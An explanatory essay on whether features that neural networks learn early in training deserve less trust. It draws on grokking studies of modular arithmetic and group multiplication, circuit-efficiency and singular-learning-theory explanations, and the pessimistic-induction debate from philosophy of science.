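# Circuit replacement during neural network training, and whether concepts learned early deserve less trust

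## The question and the ideas it needs

A neural network can solve the same problem one way early in training and another way later, even when the data stays the same. The best-known case is grokking, in which accuracy on unseen examples rises long after accuracy on the training examples is near perfect. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported and named it. They trained a small network on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start over, like the hours on a clock. The network trained on half of all the possible equations. Within 1,000 rounds of adjustment it answered nearly all of them correctly, but it did no better than chance on the other half. Its accuracy on those unseen equations changed little until about round 100,000, and it didn't match its accuracy on the training equations until near round 1,000,000.

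### Training, features and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Power and colleagues used a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about 400,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. The network takes in an equation with its answer missing, each layer combines the numbers it receives from the layer before, and the network outputs a score for every possible answer. The answer with the highest score is the network's reply.

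Training begins with random weights. A program compares the scores with the right answers, measures the mismatch with one number, the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each round is called a step. Accuracy depends only on how many answers are right, but the loss also depends on how far the right answer's score is above the others. So the loss can keep falling, and the weights can keep changing, after accuracy has reached 100 percent.

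The examples used to make these adjustments form the training set. Researchers hold back other examples, called the test set or validation set, to check whether what the network learned also works on examples it wasn't trained on. In the division experiment, the network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and no indication that 5 comes after 4. A network can get the training equations right by memorizing each one, which doesn't help with the rest of the table, or by learning a general rule.

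To find out which, researchers have to look inside the network. Running a network on an input produces activations, the intermediate numbers in the calculation. A feature is a property of the input that those activations encode, such as a noun being plural. A circuit is a set of weights and activations that together carry out an identifiable computation. A generalizing circuit computes a rule that holds for the training examples and for examples not seen in training. A memorizing circuit gives right answers on the training examples without such a rule. Because training overwrites the weights at every step, studying a network's past requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. They found a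 generalizing circuit that turns numbers into rotations around a circle, and by their account training had removed an earlier memorizing circuit after the generalizing one formed.

Grokking is defined only by two accuracy curves, and accuracy is a loose guide to what happens inside a network. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measured how cleanly a network's internal representations separate examples with different answers. Across eight runs on modular multiplication, that separation crossed a preset threshold about 950 steps before test accuracy rose sharply, in networks that needed roughly 5,000 steps to generalize. A different threshold would have given a different lead, so the order matters more than the number. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes "fake grokking", in which test accuracy jumps late even though the expected generalizing circuit never forms. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023),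 in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced the same delay in linear regression, which has no hidden layers where one circuit could replace another. A late jump in accuracy is therefore a reason to look for circuit replacement, but doesn't by itself prove that it happened.

Memorizing does not always come first. Power and colleagues saw the long delay when the training set was close to the minimum size the network needed to generalize at all. In a related task, with 25 to 30 percent of the table in the training set, removing each percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, mapped 384 configurations of a simpler network and estimated that doubling the data brings generalization about four times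 sooner, while doubling the network's width speeds it up only about 1.2 times. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic. So networks form an early, disposable solution only under certain conditions.

### Why turnover might be a reason for distrust

Still, further training does sometimes remove a memorizing circuit, even though the circuit works well on the training data. If training can remove early representations that are this successful, should an observer trust a concept less because it appeared early in training?

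Philosophers of science have a similar worry about theories, called the pessimistic induction. Many past theories predicted well for a long time but turned out to be wrong about what the world contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* gives Larry Laudan's 1981 list of examples, which includes the fluid physicists once took heat to be and the ether they thought carried light. The argument is that if most successful past theories were replaced, successful present ones are probably false too.

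The no-miracles argument, usually credited to Hilary Putnam, supports the opposite view. If theories were entirely wrong about unseen causes, it would take a miracle for them to predict as well as they do, so it is more reasonable to think they are at least partly right.

Both arguments have a counterpart in the division experiment. The memorizing solution succeeded and was later replaced, as a pessimist would expect. But a network that had captured nothing about division would need absurd luck to correctly fill in thousands of equations it had never seen. The experiment also has an advantage over the history of science. People know how arithmetic modulo 97 works, so they can check whether a circuit has it right, whereas nobody can look up whether present-day physics is true.

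Answering the question requires a definition of "trust." *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related point about the claim that separately trained networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produced their data. It argues that anyone who claims this must explain in what sense the shared structures are representations and how they differ from mere correlations.

### Four things "trustworthy" could mean

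One meaning is that the feature keeps working on new kinds of data. A good test score isn't enough to show this. In the division experiment, the unseen equations came from the same table as the training equations, with the same 97 numbers and the same operation. A network can pass that kind of test and still do poorly on different data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* reports that generalizing circuits in its transformers showed only limited transfer to facts that were new to the network.

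A feature might also deserve trust if it matches known structure in the process that made the data. Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found the numbers arranged around a circle, so that repeatedly adding 8 traces a path around it. For a task on the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, the plot showed clusters that match groupings mathematicians had defined long before. These plots are suggestive at best, because the plotting method squeezes many dimensions into two and only some of the networks showed the pattern clearly, but they illustrate what a match would look like. The check requires knowing the structure in advance, which we do for modular arithmetic but not for most of what a language model learns.

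Causal use also matters, because a researcher may be able to read a property off a network's activations even when nothing later in the calculation depends on it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for calling a pattern of activations a representation of some property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. And inserting the pattern where the property is absent must be able to make the network err in a predictable way. The arithmetic network that Nanda and colleagues studied shows why the second condition is needed. Its first layer encoded the numbers as waves of six frequencies, and a researcher could find all six there, but later layers made significant use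 of only five.

Researchers usually test whether a network uses a component by ablation, which means switching the component off and seeing what breaks. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, warns in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that a neuron may interact strongly with much of the network, so switching it off can do damage for reasons unrelated to the function a researcher is testing for. A component's role can also change during training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) follows several attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. Two of them supported a behavior earlier in training, but by step 32,000 the model did better at the same task with either one removed.

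The last meaning is retention, the survival of a feature through further training. It is the easiest to measure and the one that turnover bears on directly, but it is a poor proxy for the others. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied neurons in an image classifier that respond strongly to one category of picture. In the early and middle layers, these neurons multiplied during the first few passes through the training set and then receded, though never completely. The network learned markedly worse when the researchers suppressed this selectivity from the beginning, but suppression starting at the fifth pass made no substantial difference. The selectivity that remains in those layers at the end of training therefore seems to be left over from a period when it mattered.

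Training can preserve a feature that is irrelevant to the subject and remove a relevant one, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone trains a network to identify the poisonous specimens in a collection of 200 mushrooms, described by color, shape, gills and catalogue number, and only the poisonous ones happen to have odd numbers. Early on, the network relies on white gills, which some of the deadliest species do have, and gets 80 percent right. Later it learns to use the odd numbers and gets everything right. The gill feature then does almost nothing to lower the loss, and weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights that applies throughout training, gradually removes it. The odd-number feature stays for as long as training lasts because the network really uses it and losing it would raise the loss, even though catalogue numbers have nothing to do with whether a mushroom is poisonous.

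In this story the early concept was the better one, the reverse of what happens in grokking. The story shows only that this is possible, and it would take experiments to find out how often it happens. The phrase "real structure" also needs care, because the collector's numbering habit is part of how the data came about. It is the wrong thing to learn because the person training the network wants to know about poison. So a feature tracks real structure relative to some process that somebody cares about, and outside toy problems it can be hard to say exactly what that process is.

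### Three kinds of turnover

"Discarded" is also imprecise. Later features and circuits can replace earlier ones in several ways, and only some of these support the pessimistic view that concepts learned early deserve less trust.

In replacement, the old circuit disappears or stops mattering and a new one performs its function, as in Nanda and colleagues' account of grokking. A model can replace the circuit that carries a concept and keep using the concept, which is a much smaller change than replacing the concept itself. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, which it learns early. At first, the information about whether the subject is singular or plural travels mainly through an attention head in layer 15. Later it travels mainly through one in layer 13, and most of the neurons that had worked with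 the old head come to work with the new one. A researcher who tracked only the first head would record a loss, even though the model used the distinction between singular and plural the whole time.

In absorption, the early feature remains as part of something later. Saphra, in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, compares this dependence to the evolution of the eye, where sensitivity to light had to come before a complex eye. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) found about 50 long-lived features in each of two small language models. Most were present after the first 1 percent of training, and many later features were organized around them. If that is typical, a feature's early appearance would be a reason to trust it more.

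In cases of addition, a new circuit forms alongside the old one and both keep working. This gives little reason to distrust the older circuit, which may cover different cases. But what looks like addition can turn out to be replacement after more training. Nanda and colleagues describe a period in which the memorizing and generalizing circuits coexist, so a researcher whose last checkpoint fell in that period would report addition, even though training the network for longer would have led them to report replacement.

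### The evidence that bears on the question

No single kind of study covers all of this. Networks that researchers have fully reverse-engineered are the best place to test whether a circuit matches real structure, because the right answer in modular arithmetic is known, but these networks are tiny and their tasks are artificial. Theory is needed to explain why one circuit displaces another, which a handful of worked examples cannot do. If training favors circuits that work with smaller weights, for instance, then a circuit's survival is evidence that it needs only small weights, and whether such circuits also tend to match real structure is a separate question.

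In controlled experiments, researchers can vary when a feature is learned separately from whether it is correct. They can arrange for the general solution to appear first, or plant a false cue in the data, like the odd catalogue numbers, and then see which features remain after training. Because they built the data, they know which features should remain.

Large language models have no such answer key, and most of the evidence about them comes from measurements across checkpoints. More than one kind of measurement is needed. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, teaches its students to track both how well a simple classifier can read a concept from the activations and how much damage ablating a component does. The first shows when the concept becomes available, and the second shows when the component becomes necessary. Saphra adds in The Gradient that watching a network develop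 cannot replace intervening on it, because causal claims need interventions.

A complete record of which circuits appeared and vanished would not settle whether turnover is a reason for distrust. Philosophers have debated this question about inference for decades, using theories of heat and light as examples. Replies to those who think it is a reason for distrust depend largely on which parts of an abandoned theory produced its successes and whether its successor kept those parts. Researchers can investigate much the same question about an early circuit by experiment.

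## How a memorizing circuit gives way to an algorithm in modular addition

The most thoroughly studied case of one circuit replacing another is the small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. They worked out the model's final algorithm, then went back through its training to see when that algorithm had formed.

There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, pairs of numbers to add, and the training set held 30 percent of them, about 3,830. Each example consisted of three symbols, the two numbers and an equals sign, and the network had to give the sum. The network had one layer, in which four attention heads carried information about the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, and 512 neurons then processed it. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through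 the training set, with weight decay set to 1. The network soon got all the training sums right, but it took around 10,000 epochs to do the same for sums it had never seen.

### Adding by turning

The network learned to add by rotation, much as you could add 5 on a dial with 113 marks by turning the hand five marks. It places each number at a point on each of several circles and records the cosine and sine of the point's angle. On a circle of frequency k, going from one number to the next means moving k marks instead of one. The number a therefore has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network holds cos(wa) and sin(wa).

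The angle for a + b is the sum of the two angles, but the network has only cosines and sines to work with. Two identities from school trigonometry get around this:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Both formulas contain products, but a network mostly computes weighted sums. The attention heads do the multiplication. Each head gives each position a weight that depends on the two numbers, and that weight multiplies the information the head carries. Two of the four heads multiplied in this way, each at one frequency, while the other two mainly made the waves bigger.

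For every possible answer c, from 0 to 112, the network then computes a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on a or b, so the network can store them in its weights. The cosine of w(a + b − c) is largest when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113. The network therefore needs no separate step to reduce the sum modulo 113.

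The sum 3 + 4 modulo 5 is small enough to do by hand. The circle has five marks, 72 degrees apart, so at frequency 1 the number 3 sits at 216 degrees and the number 4 at 288. The cosine and sine are −0.81 and −0.59 for the first, 0.31 and −0.95 for the second. The first identity gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95), which is −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. Those are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the mark for 2, and 7 does leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The scores come out as follows:

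| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

At frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads its nearest rivals by 0.69. With frequency 2 added, the lead is 2.5.

The second circle matters much more when there are 113 possible answers, because a single circle leaves near-ties. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. The finished network relied on the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

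The evidence that the network computes this is unusually direct. The weights that lead from the neurons to the scores lay almost entirely in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers replaced the outputs of 433 neurons with the trigonometric formulas they seemed to follow, accuracy didn't change. Erasing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, but erasing the waves at all other frequencies lowered it by 70 percent. So the parts of the network that the description leaves out, if anything, worsened its performance.

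### Two measures of a hidden change

A network can get the training sums right by memorizing them or by using the algorithm, so its accuracy on those sums can't show when the algorithm replaced memorization. At successive points in training, Nanda and colleagues therefore used a Fourier transform to split the network's scores into waves of every frequency, then measured the loss with some of the waves removed.

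Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept. A low value means the rotation algorithm is enough to find the answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those five frequencies are removed and everything else is kept. If it is low, the network can still answer those sums in some other way, presumably from memory. Both measures require the finished network, because that is where the key frequencies are identified. The researchers also tried a version that doesn't require knowing the key frequencies. It removes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the largest loss, and the curves looked broadly similar.

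Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training data. Training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high, so the five frequencies were contributing nothing to the network's success.

Over the next 8,000 epochs, up to about epoch 9,400, training loss stayed low and test loss stayed high, but excluded loss climbed and restricted loss began to fall. The network was still getting the same training sums right while relying increasingly on rotation and less on memory. The researchers call this phase circuit formation. They attribute it to weight decay, since the algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorization needs.

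In the last phase, cleanup, which ran to about epoch 14,000, the total size of the weights and the test loss both dropped sharply. This drop in test loss is why grokking seems sudden, but it came after the algorithm had formed. A plausible reason for the delay is that the memorizing circuit, which has no stored answer for a sum it has never seen, still adds noise to the scores, and this can drown out the correct answer from the other circuit. Consistent with this, when the researchers kept only the key frequencies, accuracy improved earlier than it did in the full network.

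The algorithm gradually replaced the memorizing circuit between epochs 1,400 and 14,000. For thousands of epochs, both contributed to the network's answers in changing proportions, which makes it harder to say when a concept was learned. Test accuracy suggests that the network learned modular addition at around epoch 10,000, but excluded loss indicates that it was already relying on the algorithm thousands of epochs earlier. In four more runs from different random starting weights, the memorization phase again ended by about epoch 1,400, while the timing of the later phases varied.

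### What the early circuit was

The memorizing circuit is not known in as much detail as the algorithm, which is understood down to individual neurons. Nanda and colleagues did not identify the weights that stored, say, 17 + 50 = 67. They reasoned that a table of memorized answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so that removing five of them would leave it mostly intact, and they treated whatever survived the removal as memorization. The reasoning is plausible, since a list of separate facts has no particular periodic pattern. But this measure would also count as memorization a partly formed rotation at some other frequency that the network later abandoned.

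There is better evidence that the memorized answers eventually went away. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained transformers on the same task from four random starts. At the end of training, excluded loss, which is the loss on the training sums with the algorithm's frequencies removed, averaged 9.4. Guessing uniformly among the 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, so without those frequencies the networks did worse than uniform guessing even on sums they had trained on. The high average doesn't rule out faint traces of the memorized answers, but any that remained were no longer useful.

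As far as the evidence goes, the early circuit amounted to a list of 3,830 correct answers. The fluid theory of heat, by contrast, was a mistaken account that happened to predict well. This difference matters for the pessimist's argument because losing a list when a rule becomes available gives some reason to distrust lists, but much less reason to distrust an early rule.

The long delay vanished when networks trained on 60 percent or more of the sums, as it had with enough data in Power and colleagues' experiments. Nanda and colleagues found the same rotation algorithm in the networks that generalized at once. One trained on 70 percent of the sums used frequencies 14, 15 and 26, and the algorithm accounted for 99 percent of the variation in its scores, compared with 95 percent in the network that had grokked. A network adding modulo 401, trained on 30 percent of a much larger table, also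 generalized at once. Networks adding modulo 53, however, never generalized at a weight decay of 1 and needed a setting of 5. A small modulus gives far fewer sums to memorize, so the network can presumably store them with weights small enough to persist at the lower setting.

The same algorithm can thus appear early, late or never, and it describes addition equally well whenever it appears. It appeared late in the famous run because of the size of the training set and the strength of weight decay. If researchers had trained only on large tables, they might never have thought that true concepts come late.

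### Which parts belong to addition

The late circuit clearly matches the real structure of the problem. The numbers form a cyclic group under addition modulo 113. A group is a collection with a rule for combining any two members into another member, in which every step can be undone. It is cyclic if repeating a single step reaches every member. Rotations by multiples of a 113th of a turn combine by exactly the same rule as the numbers do. The network learned a copy of this structure even though it received the numbers as arbitrary symbols.

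The particular frequencies varied with the starting weights. The four networks that started from different weights used 2, 9, 19 and 31; 40, 44 and 53; 31, 45, 49 and 52; and 17, 32, 42 and 51, so only two of the main network's five turned up again. Since 113 is prime, every frequency places all the numbers at different points around the circle, only in a different order. Any one of them would in principle identify the right answer, so addition gives no reason to favor 14 over 15. The circuit uses waves because of how arithmetic works, but its use of the 14th wave is an accident of one training run. A researcher who had only one network and no knowledge of arithmetic would have trouble telling which feature was the accident.

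Chughtai and colleagues asked how far this pattern extends. Their main example was the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Each group has a fixed set of basic ways to do this, called irreducible representations. The researchers proposed that the networks look up a matrix for each input, multiply the two, and give the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. The algorithm for modular addition is a special case, since its group is cyclic and the irreducible representations of a cyclic group are mainly rotations at different frequencies.

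They tested seven groups and two kinds of network, with four random starts each, and concluded that the general scheme always held. Runs still varied in which representations the network learned, how many, and in what order. They call the first finding evidence for "weak universality" and the second evidence against "strong universality." If they are right, a concept's survival in one network is weak evidence that a second network would have formed it.

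In these experiments, one early concept was correct but incomplete, and the network built a better one alongside it. The early concept was the sign of a rearrangement, its simplest useful representation, which records whether the rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. The signs of two rearrangements determine the sign of their combination, so the sign is a real part of the group's structure, but it only narrows 120 possible answers to 60. In the main network, the sign appeared at around epoch 250, and the representation the network relied on most appeared at around epoch 50,000. The sign consistently came early across 50 runs. At the end of training, seven of the main network's 128 neurons still dealt with the sign, and disabling their computation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 0.0009. Removing the later representation raised the loss to 7.55, so the sign's contribution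 was small by comparison, but real.

### A dispute about how the networks do it

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the rearrangement experiment with the same kind of network but reached a different conclusion about what the network had learned. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of multiplying signs.

The trained networks sorted the 120 rearrangements of five objects into bins called cosets. One way to do this is to make five bins of 24, according to which object ends up in first place, and a group can usually be divided into cosets in many ways. A typical neuron received the same input for every rearrangement in a bin. It got one number for the left rearrangement and one for the right, and these added up to zero exactly when the combination put a particular object in a particular place. Any other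 sum ruled out that placement. There are 25 possible placements, five objects times five places, and together these tests determine the answer.

More than 99 percent of the neurons in 228 networks showed at least some of this sorting. When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five objects. An ordinary neuron outputs zero for any negative total, so it misses half the cases where its two inputs fail to cancel. If the networks work by sorting, they should do better with neurons that output the size of the total regardless of its sign. The researchers made that change to trained networks, without retraining them, and the loss went down, a result the matrix account does not predict. Stander and colleagues also showed mathematically that the strongest evidence for the matrix account, the pattern in the networks' scores,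 would also appear if the networks were counting the bins that two rearrangements share.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to settle the matter with 100 new networks. They concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons fit together. In their account, a network stores a small set of arrows in space that the rearrangements shuffle among themselves. In the simplest case there are five evenly spaced arrows, one per object. Both the matrix pattern and the bins follow from this arrangement. It also helps explain why networks learned one of two representations of the same size much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common one needs at least 5 arrows and 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 arrows and 100 neurons.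 Both belong equally to the structure of the group, so how often networks learn a representation partly depends on how many arrows and neurons it needs.

Wu and colleagues argued that anyone who really understands how a network works should be able to use that understanding to prove how accurate it is, faster than by trying every input. Using their own account, they proved at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time that trying every input would take. The account gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks, many of which turned out to depart from it in specific ways. The sorting account alone gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues say this doesn't refute it, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may have been too pessimistic.

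They also repeated the earlier team's interventions on a network for which the sorting account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. So those interventions can expose a wrong explanation, but passing them proves less than it seems to. About half the networks also don't fit the best available explanation, even though the task is tiny, its mathematics is textbook material, and every possible input is available. Both findings are reasons to be careful about calling these networks "understood."

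### Clocks, pizzas and a common description

Similar doubts arose about modular addition itself. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report that Zhong and colleagues (2023) got a different mechanism when they changed the training settings. Zhong's team named the original algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza.

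The pizza algorithm starts with the same circles but averages the two points instead of multiplying. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the midpoint between 216 and 288 degrees lies at 252 degrees, about 0.81 of the way from the center to the rim. Doubling that angle gives 504 degrees, and subtracting a full turn leaves 144, the mark for 2. The midpoint therefore contains the answer, but later parts of the network have to extract it. The midpoint moves toward the center as the two numbers get farther apart on the circle, so nearly opposite numbers produce hardly any signal at that frequency, and the network has to rely on other frequencies. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the pizza's first step as entirely linear in the two embeddings, the networks' internal codes for the input numbers, whereas the clock needs products of them.

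Which mechanism a network learns depends partly on whether its attention can vary with the input. Pizza networks give both numbers fixed, equal attention, while clock networks learn how much to give each. Zhong's team also found both mechanisms in a single network. All of these networks answer correctly, so we can't tell from accuracy which mechanism is at work.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the two mechanisms are versions of one abstract procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, dividing by 3 and leaving 2 puts a number in one bin, dividing by 5 and leaving 3 puts it in another, and 8 is the only number below 15 in both. This can't work exactly modulo 113, because 113 is prime and has no smaller factors to supply the bins. But a neuron tuned to one frequency is active only when the answer falls within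 a certain stretch of that frequency's circle, and the stretch serves as an approximate bin. Other frequencies arrange the numbers in other orders, so as frequencies are added, fewer numbers fall within all the stretches, until the right answer stands out.

This account explains why the choice of frequencies is so arbitrary. The researchers proved that randomly chosen frequencies are enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones, provided the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus. When they varied the modulus, the number of frequencies grew at roughly that rate in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks. Replacing first-layer neurons with pure waves preserved accuracy across a wide range of settings. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact bins.

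This unification supports the view that successful networks converge on something real about cyclic groups, but its description of what they share leaves out the frequencies and the way each neuron computes its wave, which is where the networks differed. The extension to all groups is still a conjecture, and it relies on the sorting account of rearrangements, which Wu and colleagues found incomplete. Even for addition, McCracken and colleagues report a difference they can't explain. The simplest one-layer networks, without learned codes for the input numbers, use nearly all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus, while networks with an added layer or learned codes use only a handful.

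## Theories of why one circuit displaces another

Analysis of trained networks has shown that an algorithm displaced memorized answers in modular addition, but not why. Researchers disagree about what decides the order in which solutions appear. Candidates include the size of the weights, the complexity of the solution, the scale of the random starting weights, and the way computers round numbers. The answer affects how much an observer can infer from when a concept was learned. If training discards early solutions because they are false, a concept's early appearance is a reason to trust it less. If training discards them because they require weights that are too large, or because of a setting someone chose before training began, an early concept may be just as accurate as a late one.

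### Circuits that need less weight

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains displacement by differences in how efficiently circuits use their weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores, or logits, from weights of small total size. Once a network gets every training example right, increasing its weights still lowers the loss by producing larger logits, while weight decay shrinks the weights. When two circuits both give the right answers, strengthening the more efficient one lowers the loss more for the same weight decay penalty, so training gradually shifts weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

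On this theory, grokking happens only if the task allows both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, and the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn than the memorizing one. If it weren't slower to learn, the network would generalize from the start instead of after a delay.

Varma and colleagues tested whether these ingredients are enough by simulating a model with two fixed tables of answers. One table gave correct answers for all examples, while the other gave correct answers for the training examples but confident, wrong answers for the rest. Training adjusted only how much each table contributed to the output. With all three ingredients present, the correct table's contribution began to grow significantly only around step 2,500, and test loss fell late. When the researchers made the correct table less efficient, its contribution never grew. When both contributions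 could grow equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss. The researchers set the efficiencies and speeds by hand, so the simulation shows what follows from the three ingredients but not that real networks have them.

Varma and colleagues argue that a rule becomes more efficient relative to a list as the training set grows. A memorizing circuit has to store almost every new example, which takes more weight. A circuit that computes the rule already gives the right answer for new examples, so it doesn't have to change.

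Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rule for addition needs 600 units of weight however many sums the training set contains, while memorizing needs half a unit per sum. Memorizing 400 sums takes 200 units, less than the rule, but memorizing 3,000 takes 1,500, which is more. The two solutions need the same weight at 1,200 sums, which is the critical dataset size. Doubling the penalty on weights doubles it for both solutions, so the critical size stays at 1,200. In practice, the weight needed for memorizing may not grow linearly with the number of sums, but the argument only requires that it grow.

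To test this on real networks, the researchers trained some that only memorized and some that only used the rule. For the first kind, they assigned random answers to the training sums, which left no rule to find. For the second, they used large datasets and checked that more than 95 percent of the size of the logits came from the waves of the rotation algorithm. The memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach a given logit as the training set grew, while the others needed about the same weights at every training set size. Individual runs varied a good deal, and a few memorizing networks were more efficient than the ones using the rule. The researchers suspect that some choices of frequency are more efficient than others.

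### Losing a correct rule

If there is a critical dataset size, a network that has learned a correct rule should lose it when its training set shrinks below that size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table of sums modulo 113, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from near perfect to near zero. The threshold was sharp and almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. They found the same behavior on many other tasks and named it ungrokking.

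Neural networks often forget old material when they train on something new, but these networks were training only on sums they had already seen. The remaining sums all obeyed the rule, and the circuit that computed it still got them right. Training replaced this circuit, which held the true concept the networks had learned early, because it had become less efficient than memorizing the short list of remaining sums.

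Efficiency has some connection with truth, because a false rule has exceptions, and a network has to use extra weight to memorize them. But this only works if the exceptions are in the training data. In the earlier mushroom example, a network relying on white gills would have to memorize 40 specimens. A network relying on odd catalogue numbers would have none to memorize, even among 20,000 specimens, if the collector kept numbering them the same way. Efficiency therefore favors rules over memorized lists, but it doesn't favor a rule about poison over a rule about the collector's numbering.

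Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up using both. The theory does not require this, since training could also settle on one of them. Varma and colleagues looked for such mixed outcomes in 200 runs, ten at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six ended in what they call semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy (83 percent in one run). Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. The low count is unsurprising, because the critical size varies with each run's random start, which makes an even match rare.

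The theory's main limit, as Varma and colleagues say, is that it relies on weight decay, and networks sometimes grok without any. They suspect that ordinary training has a similar but weaker effect, which would also explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets smaller. The theory also assumes, without explaining why, that networks learn the generalizing circuit more slowly, which is what makes the memorizing circuit come first. And it relies on a clean split between an inefficient solution that is learned quickly and an efficient one that is learned slowly. The researchers expect circuits in language models, which have to combine spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, to vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned.

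### Loss against complexity

Total weight is one measure of a solution's complexity. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, uses another, the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC depends on how many nearby weight settings work almost as well as the solution, meaning that their loss is within a small tolerance of the solution's loss. These settings fill less volume as the tolerance gets smaller. If the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to the tolerance raised to some power, that power is the LLC.

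A model with two weights illustrates the local learning coefficient (LLC). Suppose the loss rises with the square of the distance from the solution. If both weights matter, the settings that keep the loss within a given tolerance form a disc. Making the tolerance 100 times tighter makes the disc's area 100 times smaller, so the LLC is 1. If only one weight matters, the settings form a strip, which becomes only 10 times narrower, so the LLC is 1/2. A solution with a low LLC therefore depends on getting few things exactly right. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes the LLC as a kind of effective parameter count.

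Watanabe's theory combines this measure with the loss in a quantity called free energy. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

free energy ≈ n × loss + LLC × log n

where n is the number of examples and log is the natural logarithm. The formula describes Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner assigns a probability to every possible weight setting and updates these probabilities as examples come in. Most of the probability goes to solutions with low free energy. Because n grows much faster than log n, simplicity counts for more when there are few examples and accuracy counts for more when there are many.

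Suppose that one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than its rival's but an LLC that is lower by 20. It stays ahead until 0.01 × n equals 20 × log n, which happens near n = 19,800:

| Examples | Penalty for the simple solution's extra loss | Penalty for its rival's extra complexity | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | Simple |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Neither |
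| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | Accurate |

Carroll and colleagues use this tradeoff to explain why some transformers first learn a general method for regression and later specialize in the problems they trained on. They present the formula as an analogy, because networks learn by making small adjustments to one setting of the weights, not by updating probabilities over all possible settings. It is also unclear what n corresponds to when a network sees the same examples repeatedly.

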